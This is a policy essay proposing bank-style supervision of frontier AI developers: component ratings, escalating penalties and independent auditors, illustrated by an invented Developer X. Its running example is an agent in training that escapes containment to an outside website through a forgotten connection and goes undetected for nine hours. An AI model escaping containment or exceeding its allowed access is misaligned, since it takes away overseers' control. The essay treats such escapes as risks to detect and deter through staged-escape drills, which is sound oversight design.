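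A developer would earn a 1 by doing clearly better than the baseline of required conduct, and a 2 by meeting the baseline, apart from minor breaches it was already fixing. A 3 would mean a breach that could lead to serious harm if it continued, and a 4 would mean a weakness that could cause serious harm at any time. A 5 would mean the developer could not or would not stop a danger already under way. The table gives examples of a good and a bad grade for each component.

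| Component | What might earn a 2 | What might earn a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Outside teams fail to copy the weights, and the developer quickly fixes small lapses | An outside team copies the weights, or known gaps stay open for months |
| Capability testing | The developer tests the version it will use and records the bad results | It tests an older version or drops the tests that went badly |
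| Containing agents during training | Staff notice and stop a staged escape within minutes | An agent reaches an outside system and nobody notices for hours |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents reach the supervisor on time | Outsiders discover serious incidents first |
| Governance | Directors hear bad news and act on it | Managers overrule the safety staff without giving reasons |

Each grade should appear beside the audit's assurance level, because a grade of 2 based on a week of model testing deserves less trust than one based on months of work inside the company.

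The examiner also needs to be able to consider dangers that nobody has anticipated. Under the proposed CAMELS revision, examiners could consider a factor outside the official list only in exceptional circumstances or when business practices had changed, and they would have to explain why. Business practices in AI change every few months, so an examiner of AI developers would use this exception often. Requiring an explanation is still sensible, because the developer could then challenge it and the supervisor could add the factor to the list.

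### Scoring Developer X

Developer X is an invented company. Its examiner gives it a 2 for security, because it left a few permissions to copy its weights in place too long but fixed the fault within three weeks. It also gets a 2 for both capability testing and governance. It gets a 3 for incident reporting, after sending two reports late. It gets a 4 for containing agents during training, because in a drill an agent reached an outside website through a forgotten connection and the staff took nine hours to notice.

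Developer X's five grades average 2.6. If the composite had to equal the worst component, it would be 4. A third method, which turns the CAMELS guidance into a firm rule, would round the average to a whole number but never let the composite be more than one grade better than the worst component. Developer X would then get a 3.

The next table shows how the three methods rate Developer X before and after each of two possible improvements, and how they rate an invented rival, Developer Y, which is weak on every component. The grades are in the same order as the components above.

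| Developer | Component grades | Average | Worst component | Average with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X today | 2, 2, 4, 3, 2 | 2.6 | 4 | 3 |
| X after improving security and governance | 1, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2.2 | 4 | 3 |
| X after fixing containment | 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 2.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |

An improvement in any area counts equally toward the average. Developer X can reach 2.2 by closing the forgotten connection and watching its agents properly, or by improving two areas that were already satisfactory. If the second option is cheaper, the developer has a reason to choose it instead. Doubling the weight of containment would help little, since it would only raise the present average from 2.6 to 2.8.

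Using the worst component score as the composite makes the dangerous weakness obvious but hides almost everything else. Developer X gets the same 4 as Developer Y, and could let its security deteriorate to a 4 without changing its composite. It would also get no credit for improving anything except containment. Its managers might reasonably focus only on containment for a few months, but they would have little reason to keep the other areas in order.

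The average with a limit avoids the worst of both problems. Developer X cannot get a 2 until it fixes containment, but it still gets a better rating than Developer Y. However, a 3 sounds mediocre rather than alarming, and someone who saw only the composite would not learn that an agent had spent nine hours outside containment.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, opposes letting one component dominate a bank's rating. American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul* quotes his statement that a bank's health "is the sum of its parts". That is plausible for banks, because ample capital can make up for a bad year's earnings. An AI developer's strengths are less likely to make up for its weaknesses. Even if Developer X guarded its weights perfectly and reported every incident within the hour, its agents could still use the forgotten connection. Some strengths would partly offset weaknesses,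 as tight containment would limit the damage from a dangerous ability that the tests had missed, but not enough to justify a simple average.

Gould also complains that the management grade double-counts faults that examiners have already marked down under another component. The same could happen to Developer X. If its examiner downgraded governance to a 3 only because containment was poor, the average would rise to 2.8 without any new evidence. She should downgrade governance only for something the directors did or failed to do, such as postponing the repair after reading about the nine hours.

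An AI supervisor could probably do without a composite rating at first. The bank agencies use theirs to sort more than 8,500 institutions (Morgan Lewis, *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated*, 2026), but five developers with five grades each would fit on one page. The Federal Reserve no longer gives numerical ratings to holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Since 2019 it has instead assessed whether they broadly meet its expectations on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

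A single number would be easier for directors and legislators to remember. It could also trigger automatic privileges, like those well-managed banks receive. A developer with good grades might be free to start a larger training run without asking first. But the supervisor could instead grant this privilege only to developers with no component rated worse than 2, which would give Developer X a strong reason to fix its containment and its late reports.

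### Grading without past failures

Correia and colleagues could check that banks rated 5 failed more often than banks rated 4. Nobody can do this for AI developers, because disasters are so rare that a few years without one prove little. If several developers were rated 4 and no disaster followed, they would complain that the examiners had exaggerated, and the examiners would have no figures to rebut them.

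The supervisor could instead check the grades against smaller events. If the containment grades are informative, developers with a 4 should have more escapes over the following year than developers with a 2. But counting only reported escapes would favour companies that do not look for them. Staged escapes would be a fairer test, because the supervisor would know how many there were. She could give the grades in March, run the tests without warning in September, and see whether the developers with better grades caught more of the escapes. After several years she would have only a few dozen results, and they might be of little help in predicting the rarest and worst disasters.

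With so few developers, it is hard to separate the effect of a company's weakness on its rating from the effect of an examiner's strictness. Beyhaghi and colleagues could measure a bank examiner's strictness because they could see how she graded other banks. If one team spent years at Developer X and never worked anywhere else, nobody could tell whether the developer's rating of 4 reflected the company or the team. The same containment specialist should therefore grade containment at every developer, even if each company also has a resident team.

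The supervisor could also write a dozen files describing imaginary developers and have every examiner grade them each year before starting real work. If one examiner's grades averaged 3.6 and another's averaged 2.8, they could discuss why. If the average across all examiners fell from 3.2 to 2.7 over three years while the files stayed the same, the supervisor would know that the examiners had become more lenient. This check would be especially useful during a boom, when a strict grade might delay a product that investors were waiting for.

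The examiner should be free to give every developer a 4. With so few companies, it would also be tempting to give the best one a 1 and grade the others against it, but if all five took hours to notice an escape, the fastest would still be dangerous.

### Grades that reward paperwork

A developer that wants a better grade may find it easier to improve its documents than its conduct. Developer X could respond to its 4 by writing a 90-page containment policy, appointing a committee and recording that every engineer had completed a training course. An examiner with limited technical knowledge might welcome evidence she could check and give it a 2, even if the forgotten connection was still open.

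The CAMELS revision addresses this complaint by giving less weight to policies, procedures and documentation. *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (Scott, 2026) instead recommends measuring management better. It calls for regulators to work with the industry and others on rules of evidence and example metrics, so that examiners can judge managers fairly and consistently. This seems the better approach for AI, because poor management may be the only warning before an accident.

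For each component, the rules of evidence could specify what an examiner must see before giving a good grade. A policy might be enough to avoid a 5, but a 2 for containment would require the developer to pass an unannounced drill. A 2 for incident reporting would require the examiner to search the logs for incidents and confirm that the developer had reported them. The developer could still use its 90-page policy to explain its methods, but the length would not affect the grade.

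Some missing documents matter. If Developer X had no list of who must respond to weekend alarms, an escaped agent might go unstopped until Monday, whereas unsigned committee minutes would have little effect. An examiner can usually tell which gaps matter by asking what would have happened differently if the paperwork had been complete. She needs to understand the developer's systems well enough to know when the answer she gets is wrong.

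Drills can also become a formality. Once developers know that the examiner times their response to an agent visiting an outside website, they may build a very good alarm for websites and neglect other escape routes. She should change the method of escape each time and sometimes let a specialist from outside the agency choose it. She should also give less credit for a fast response if the developer's staff knew she was coming and were watching for the drill.

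## Raising penalties in steps

Developer X got a 4 for containment because an agent reached an outside website and the staff took nine hours to notice. The supervisor still has to make the company close the forgotten connection that the agent used, and she should decide in advance what will happen if it is slow or refuses. American bank supervisors have a long sequence of responses for this purpose, most of them mild.

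### The bank supervisor's sequence

A bank examiner who finds a minor weakness may suggest an improvement. If the weakness is more serious, she issues a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that explains the fault, its possible effects and what the bank must do. The Federal Reserve has a separate version for faults that need immediate attention, and the FDIC marks its most serious findings for the bank's directors.

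If the bank does not respond in time, or the problem is serious enough, the agency turns to enforcement. According to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, this often begins with a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement in which the bank commits to specific fixes. Formal steps come after that.

| Step | What happens | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Informal advice | The examiner suggests an improvement | None needed, because the bank may decline |
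| Matter requiring attention | The examiner tells the bank in writing to correct a fault | General supervisory powers; not binding in itself |
| Private agreement | The bank promises specific repairs | The bank's consent |
| Public order | The agency orders the bank to stop a practice | Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, since 1966 |
| Fine | The bank or a responsible person pays for each day of misconduct | Section 8 and a parallel law, since 1978 |
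| Removal of officers | The agency removes a responsible manager or director | Section 8, since 1966 |
| Loss of insurance or charter | The FDIC ends the bank's deposit insurance, or the agency that chartered the bank closes it | Section 8 for insurance; banking law for closure |

An "unsafe or unsound practice" at a bank can justify a public order, a fine or the loss of insurance. The statute, as excerpted in the Federal Register (2026), sets a fine of up to $25,000 a day for a reckless practice that forms part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or enriches the person responsible. The maximum is higher for someone who knowingly causes a substantial loss. An agency can also issue a temporary order before its hearings end if the bank might become insolvent in the meantime.

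Supervisors also have leverage because banks need their permission for mergers and new branches. Tarullo observes that banks may fix faults much more diligently around the time they apply to merge, since a delay could ruin the deal. An AI supervisor would have similar leverage if developers needed her permission to begin a larger training run.

### Why a severe penalty makes mild ones work

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain the logic of such a sequence in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture a regulator's responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and the loss of a licence at the tip. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the company will not cooperate and comes back down once it does. Punishing every fault gives even willing companies a reason to hide things and hire lawyers, while persuasion alone fails with companies that profit from ignoring the regulator.

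In theory, the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid affect how developers respond to the mild ones at the base. Suppose a repair would cost a developer $5 million, and the fine for ignoring a warning letter is $2 million. If nothing worse can follow, the developer saves $3 million by ignoring the letter. Now suppose the supervisor can also order a developer that still refuses to halt training for a month, which would cost it $100 million. If the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a halt, ignoring the letter has an expected cost of $12 million (2 + 0.1 × 100), so it makes the repair after the letter and the supervisor doesn't have to order the halt.

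But if the developer puts the chance of a halt at 2 per cent, it will expect ignoring the letter to cost only $4 million on average, and will leave the fault alone. The two cases differ only in how likely the developer thinks the supervisor is to use the law.

Experience in banking fits the theory. In *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*, Tarullo (2022) draws on his years at the Federal Reserve and writes that supervisors' advice is not legally binding, but banks usually follow it, partly because supervisors can back it with formal enforcement, ratings and approvals. Banks may also follow advice because it is sensible, so their compliance does not show how much the threat influences them.

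### Taking away the supervisor's choice

A supervisor with discretion over when to escalate can delay. After the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, Congress limited this discretion for bank regulators through a system called prompt corrective action. Regulators sort banks into five categories by how much capital they have. As a bank falls into the lower categories, the regulator must impose some restrictions and may impose others, such as making the bank dismiss directors. In the lowest category, the agency that chartered the bank can close it.

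The rule is clear, but capital often falls too late to give a useful warning. At the end of 2022, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank had a main capital ratio of 12 per cent, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature Bank in New York had 10 per cent. Neither ratio was low enough for regulators to act under the rule. Both banks failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $22.5 billion to the deposit insurance fund.

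GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. The agencies set up a working group and then decided not to ask Congress for such triggers. FDIC officials later acknowledged that the triggers could help, but worried that the warning signs of the last crisis might be irrelevant to the next. Federal Reserve officials argued that specific criteria for escalation would leave examiners too little room to respond to new risks. These are good reasons not to rely on triggers alone, but regulators have rarely escalated concerns using a discretionary power they already have. Another part of the law lets them demand a repair plan from a bank with poor management or controls, and between January 2018 and GAO's 2024 report the FDIC used it to escalate a concern only three times. The Federal Reserve said it had not used it for that purpose at all.

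An AI supervisor has no equivalent of the capital ratio, but she can use events as triggers. A missed deadline, a failed drill or an unreported escape is easier to establish than a model's overall danger, and can happen well before a disaster.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors found many of Silicon Valley Bank's faults. They issued 54 findings from 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank closed on 10 March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The oldest dated from 5 June 2019. Twelve of the 31 were classed as needing immediate attention.

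On 2 November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity, including the design of its stress tests and its emergency plan. That autumn the team also considered a poor grade for governance, but decided with senior colleagues that it did not yet have enough support for one because other examiners had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. Another examination led to three more findings on 31 May 2022, about the board, risk management and internal audit. On 17 August 2022 the supervisors lowered the bank's composite rating from 2 to 3. They still gave it a 2 for liquidity, down from a 1.

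The supervisors then began to draft a private agreement. Officials from four offices had to work on it, and they paused to consider whether upcoming examinations might add to it. On 1 December the team warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion so far that year. When the bank failed, 205 days after the downgrade, the agreement was still a draft. The supervisors had been escalating for sixteen months and had not completed the third step in the table.

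Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a private agreement about its computer systems, but they dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. A bank that sees this happen has less reason to fear the next warning. Barr led the review, which puts part of the blame on a change in policy under his predecessor, so he had some reason to favor this explanation. The effect of the change is hard to judge, as the review acknowledges.

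The Federal Reserve's written procedures listed ten factors for examiners to consider before escalating, including the number of open findings, but set no threshold for that number. Its officials told GAO that Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many open findings as the average bank in its group. In November 2024, GAO added that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standard for governance and risk management, which may also have delayed stronger action.

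A signed agreement in September 2022 might have come too late. Interest rates had already risen, the bank's bonds had lost value, and the draft dealt with governance and cash management. An agreement in November 2021 would have had a better chance of helping. Supervisors at the FDIC were also slow to act on Signature Bank. They told the bank in 2018 to improve its stress tests and emergency planning, but those findings were still open when it failed, and the FDIC took enforcement action only the day before the failure.

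Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider enforcement if a bank has not corrected a serious finding by the end of an examination cycle, and they must justify in writing any decision not to pursue it. Under this rule, they would have had to consider enforcement against Signature Bank as early as 2019. The Federal Reserve found a bias toward delay in its own supervisors, who kept seeking consensus and collecting evidence while Silicon Valley Bank got worse. The FDIC's rule counters this bias by requiring examiners to explain any delay.

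### The retreat from formal notices

Bank supervisors have issued formal criticism less often since 2025. Unnamed industry executives said that examiners were replacing "matters requiring attention" with gentler messages and had cancelled or narrowed some examinations, according to Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025). Most of the changes concerned subjects such as climate risk and diversity.

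The OCC and FDIC then set stricter limits in a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it departs from prudent standards and either has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. In 1966, the official whose definition Congress relied on referred only to the "possible consequences" of a practice.

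The agencies' original proposal set a somewhat lower bar for a matter requiring attention. An examiner could issue one if she could reasonably expect material financial harm, or if the bank had broken a banking law. Otherwise she could only make a suggestion, which the agency could not treat as anything stronger. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The OCC has also published its manual on matters requiring attention for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

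Barr had objected to the proposal in November 2025, warning that a bank with "woefully deficient" controls against money laundering might escape a formal finding until it had broken the law or examiners could point to financial harm. He also criticised the Federal Reserve for dropping its presumption that a large bank with significant deficiencies would face enforcement, and for planning to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Another initiative, which Barr called a bad idea, would let a bank's internal auditors decide whether it had fixed a fault, without an examiner checking. Under a similar rule, Developer X's own staff could declare the forgotten connection closed.

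Silicon Valley Bank's open findings give both sides some support. About half concerned computer systems, data and suppliers. Only one, from 15 November 2022, concerned the bank's models of interest rate risk, and that risk did much to destroy the bank. The agencies are therefore right that examiners can spread their attention too thinly. But the findings about cash and the board were also largely about process. In November 2021 an examiner would have struggled to prove that a badly designed stress test was likely to cause material harm, so the new rule might have discouraged some of the best warnings along with the distractions.

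The bank rule uses the wrong test for AI, because most of the harm from an accident could fall on people other than the developer. An AI supervisor should issue a formal finding whenever a fault could seriously harm outsiders, even without showing that it probably will. The supervisor can make suggestions about everything else, so that formal findings don't overwhelm the developer.

### How large a fine has to be

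Suppose a developer can gain $200 million by releasing a model before it has finished the required tests, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the supervisor will find out. Call the gain G, the chance of detection p and the fine F. A developer that cares only about its average profit will obey the rule if the expected fine exceeds the gain:

p × F > G, so F > G ÷ p = $200 million ÷ 0.5 = $400 million

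A fine of $200 million, equal to the gain, would still leave the developer $100 million ahead on average, because it would pay the fine only half the time.

Better detection makes smaller fines effective. If examiners inside the company raised the chance of detection to 80 per cent, any fine above $250 million would be enough. With a 10 per cent chance, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. Delay makes larger fines necessary. If appeals put off payment for three years and the developer could earn 10 per cent a year on the money, the $400 million threshold would rise to about $532 million. If courts also overturned one fine in five, it would rise to about $665 million.

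A fine at the bank statute's rate of $25,000 a day would take almost 44 years to reach $400 million. American state laws on frontier AI cap fines far below that amount.

The gain from releasing early is the hardest figure to estimate. Being first with a much better model might be worth $200 million or $5 billion, and the developer has an incentive to give the supervisor the lower estimate. The executive who decides to release early may also collect a bonus this year, while shareholders pay the fine later. The power to remove officers helps because it penalizes the person who made the decision.

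The supervisor could avoid estimating the gain by imposing a delay as the penalty. If a developer released a model three weeks early and had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the same formula suggests delaying its next release by more than six weeks (3 ÷ 0.5). Both sides can count weeks, but this method assumes that a week's delay costs the developer about as much as a week's lead was worth, which will not always be true.

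### What happens to Developer X

An AI supervisor could start at different steps for different faults. For Developer X's rating of 2 on security, the supervisor would only give advice. For its 3 on incident reporting, the supervisor would issue a written finding with an ordinary deadline. For its 4 on containment, the supervisor would issue a written finding and require an immediate safeguard. Until the company closes the forgotten connection, it could run agents on the affected machines only while a person watches them.

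The table sets out what follows if the company does not fix its containment. Day 0 is the day it receives the finding.

| Step | Trigger | Requirement and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | The grade of 4 | Close the connection within 24 hours, list all other outside connections by day 14, and be able to detect an escape within 15 minutes by day 30 |
| Closer monitoring | A missed deadline, or a failed drill after day 30 | Send network alarms directly to the examiners from the next day, sign a private repair agreement within 7 days, and face a new drill within 21 days |
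| Halt to a class of training runs | A second failed drill, or a real escape at any time | Within 12 hours, stop all training in which agents can run code on networked machines; resume after passing two different drills |
| Delayed release | No pass within 30 days of the halt | Release no new model until 30 days after passing both drills |
| Fine and removal of officers | A breach of the halt or delay, or a false statement to an examiner | Pay within 60 days a fine based on the gain and the chance of detection; replace the responsible manager within 14 days |
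| Loss of permission to train | A second breach, or hiding a real escape | Stop all frontier training within 24 hours, for at least six months, and then reapply |

Suppose Developer X closes the connection on the first day. On day 34 the examiner stages an escape by another route and the staff take 50 minutes to notice, so closer monitoring begins. On day 55 they take 25 minutes, which is an improvement but still a failure, so the halt begins that evening, eight weeks after the finding. The company can go on training models that have no access to networked machines. It can resume the rest once it passes two drills, and the examiners can stop receiving its alarms if it has no further failures for 90 days.

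Each step would take effect automatically when triggered, unless the head of the agency suspended it for up to 14 days and gave reasons in writing. This combines the certainty of prompt corrective action with the FDIC's requirement for a written explanation. The power to suspend a step allows for judgement when, for example, a drill fails because the examiner's software crashed. The agency would publish its orders from the halt onwards, but withhold the details of any unresolved fault.

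Developer X might try to keep a run going by renaming it, so the order should define the class by what the agents can do, such as run code and reach a network, rather than by the project's name or purpose. The deadlines are guesses, and a supervisor would need to hold drills at several developers to find out whether 15 minutes is easy, demanding or impossible.

None of this would work under a voluntary agreement, because Developer X could withdraw on day 54. Congress would have to authorise each step, as it did for banks. The temporary order in banking law is a good model for the halt, since it lets the agency stop a dangerous practice before holding the full hearing.

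### Harm that nobody can undo

Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator can start mildly because she can impose a harsher penalty later. For example, she can fine a restaurant next month if it ignores a friendly warning about its kitchen. But if an AI developer ignores a warning about its security and someone steals its model's weights, no later penalty will get them back.

For faults of this kind, the supervisor should start with the halt. A halt is much easier to reverse than a theft, and can cost less than it first appears. Suppose stopping a class of training runs for two weeks would cost a developer $140 million, and an escape during those weeks could do $50 billion of damage. The halt would be worthwhile if the chance of an escape were above 0.28 per cent (140 million ÷ 50 billion). Nobody can measure a chance that small, so this calculation can't settle whether to order a halt, but it does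 show that the supervisor need not think an escape likely before acting.

Developers may stop reporting faults if every report can lead to a halt. An engineer who finds an open connection might close it and say nothing. The supervisor can reduce this temptation by treating a halt as a precaution rather than a punishment. A developer that reports its own fault might still have to stop the affected runs until it makes the repair, but it would pay no fine, keep its managers and get credit for the report in its next rating. One that hid the same fault would face both the halt and the penalties. Some engineers would still stay quiet to avoid a two-week delay.

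### Penalties too drastic to use

For about a century after 1863, federal supervisors of national banks had few options between advising a bank and closing it. Closing a bank for a modest breach could deprive a town of credit, so the OCC often took no action on violations. If a bank was imprudent but had broken no specific law, the agency had no legal response. Tarullo describes remedies such as closure as often "too drastic to be invoked", and Congress added intermediate steps in 1966 and 1978 for this reason.

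An AI supervisor whose only serious power was to revoke a licence would have the same problem on a larger scale. If there were five frontier developers, closing one would remove a fifth of the industry. Government offices, hospitals and other companies would lose a system they used every day. The developer would warn that foreign rivals were catching up, and its investors would appeal to the White House. Its managers could predict all this and conclude that the supervisor would not revoke the licence.

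The intermediate steps are easier to use. A developer that had to halt one class of training runs for six weeks could carry on with the rest of its business, so its managers would have less reason to think the supervisor was bluffing. Even the final step can be narrower than closing the company. If Developer X lost its permission to train frontier models for six months, customers such as hospitals could keep using its existing models, unless those were themselves the danger. The supervisor would still find the decision difficult, because the developer's researchers might leave for competitors in the meantime and some of its investors would probably lose a great deal of money.

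## Keeping auditors independent and competent

The penalties on Developer X rose only because an examiner reported that its staff took 50 minutes, and later 25, to notice a staged escape. If Developer X had chosen and paid the examiner, it could have avoided those penalties without asking anyone to lie, by hiring a firm that always gave a day's notice of its drills.

### Why a paid auditor goes easy

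Suppose an audit firm earns $3 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years, so the client is worth $15 million. If a failing report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to leave, honestly failing the developer costs the firm $6 million on average (0.4 × 15). If the regulator catches one false report in ten, the fine would have to exceed $60 million to make honesty the cheaper choice. Actual fines can be far smaller. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* cites the accountants for FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, who paid $745,000.

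### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. The factories chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed this arrangement.

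Under the old system, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

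Near the end of the second year, the researchers had engineers from independent colleges repeat the measurements at plants still under this system. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

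At the start of the experiment, the researchers had placed about half of the 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. The engineers re-checked a random fifth of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

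Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance. Several firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants they had not chosen. This suggests that the old arrangement, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused most of the false reporting. But the new rules did not end it. Auditors still put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

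The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, mostly because the dirtiest ones discharged less into the water. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which drops to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The plants had good reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

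Duflo and colleagues tested all four rules together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the rules depend on one another, because higher pay alone would leave room for bribes, and auditors would still want a reputation for leniency if re-checks were the only change. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, though other changes that year might explain part of the rise.

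An AI supervisor could adopt the re-checks wherever an audit gives a definite answer. A second team could examine another sample of permissions to copy the weights, or time another drill. The Gujarat engineers typically arrived ten days after the auditor. An AI developer might have changed its software by then, so it would have to preserve the relevant logs and versions of its models. A judgement that the directors had taken a warning seriously would be much harder to re-check.

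### Rating agencies and Enron

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into investments and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. According to Scholl, if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade of AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give that grade lost business immediately, while any penalty for inflated ratings would come years later and would not threaten its survival. The agencies' government certification did not change these incentives.

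Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex investments more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

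Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen earned millions from this work and ignored signs of fraud. A client that buys consulting from its auditor can punish the auditor by cancelling a project without telling anyone why, whereas a dismissal would attract attention.

Anthropic's first embedded team comes from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to CNBC, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Accenture therefore has two reasons to keep Anthropic happy, and outsiders do not know how much either arrangement is worth. There is no evidence that Faculty has softened a finding. Anthropic says the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement and that funding should eventually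 come from pooled or government sources.

### Scholl's objection to competing verifiers

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks licensed verifiers would repeat the history of the rating agencies. Developers would prefer whichever verifier approved their models most quickly and cheaply, so each verifier would do only the minimum that the government required. Some AI customers might see light checks as a sign that a developer was concentrating on useful features, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on others. In some other markets, customers would object to light checks. People who buy a building, for example, want good fire precautions because they don't want it to burn down.

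The government could assign verifiers at random, but Scholl argues that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make them improve their tests.

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers. He told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff", and that government oversight is therefore essential. Under his plan, a verifier could lose its licence if it failed to deliver the results the government set. According to an article in Fortune (2026), compulsory verification would draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into a field whose experts now mostly work for the developers.

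Freedman's reply depends on the government noticing bad work, which is hard before a disaster. Hughes, who advocates bank-style supervision, shares Scholl's worry and argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would have developers hire licensed evaluators, recalls the conflicts of interest at the rating agencies.

Scholl is probably too pessimistic about random assignment. The auditors in Gujarat could not compete for clients, but they competed for accuracy bonuses in the second year. A government could likewise assign verifiers at random and give more work to those whose findings held up when a second team checked them. It could separately fund research into better tests. Rewarding verifiers this way would work best for findings that a second team can check, and would do little to encourage good judgement about unfamiliar dangers.

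### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies removes one source of pressure and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Industry levy | The developer's control over the fee | The developer may still choose the auditor |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Bribes and job offers |
| Ban on consulting and shares | Other income that depends on the developer | The audit fee |
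| Cooling-off period | The prospect of a job with the developer next month | The prospect of a job later |
| Rotation | Friendships and loyalty to old findings | The next auditor may also want to please |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy of about 0.05 per cent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would both choose and pay the assessors. However, a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, and so would pay little. Thomas wants to fund his industry body through a levy on suppliers of computing power, which would be harder to avoid. Whichever levy is used should be compulsory, so that a developer can't stop paying after a bad report.

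A lottery needs enough auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but there are only a handful of experienced AI evaluation groups. A biology specialist cannot replace a security team, so the supervisor would have to hold a separate draw for each subject. It would also have to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest.

Brundage and colleagues recommend limits on consulting, public registers of conflicts of interest, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also say that payment should not depend on an audit's result. Gujarat's bonuses are compatible with this rule because they rewarded accuracy whether a plant passed or failed.

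A ban on owning shares would be harder on the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many experts will come from AI companies and may hold shares that they cannot sell yet. An auditor with shares in Anthropic has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic and severe with OpenAI, so assigning her to audit a rival would not solve the problem. Her former employer could instead buy the shares at a price fixed before she started work as an auditor.

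American law requires many senior bank examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. A similar rule for AI auditors would be reasonable, but their skills go out of date quickly and some good candidates would refuse the job. The audit body could make the rule more acceptable by paying departing auditors for part of the wait.

The OCC limits an examiner-in-charge, who leads the team at a bank, to five years there. Hughes suggests three years for AI because the technology changes so fast. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the SEC told Congress after Enron's collapse that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

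Rotation probably works better for salaried examiners than for hired firms. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but each new auditor had the same reason to please the plant as the last. Rotation also loses knowledge that is slow to build. METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to understand one attack. A supervisor could keep some of this knowledge by replacing a third of the team each year. It could also move individual examiners between developers, which avoids excluding a whole organisation that has no substitute.

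### Dependence on access

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still be reluctant to upset them, because it depends on them for access. METR refuses payment from AI companies, although it uses their free computing credits, and says it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Yet its *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges that the need for good relations with developers affected how it designed the exercise. For example, METR offered participating companies a "silent exit", which let them withdraw without the public knowing. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the published results leave out a company that disliked what it saw.

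Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that she has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want developers to "let us back in".

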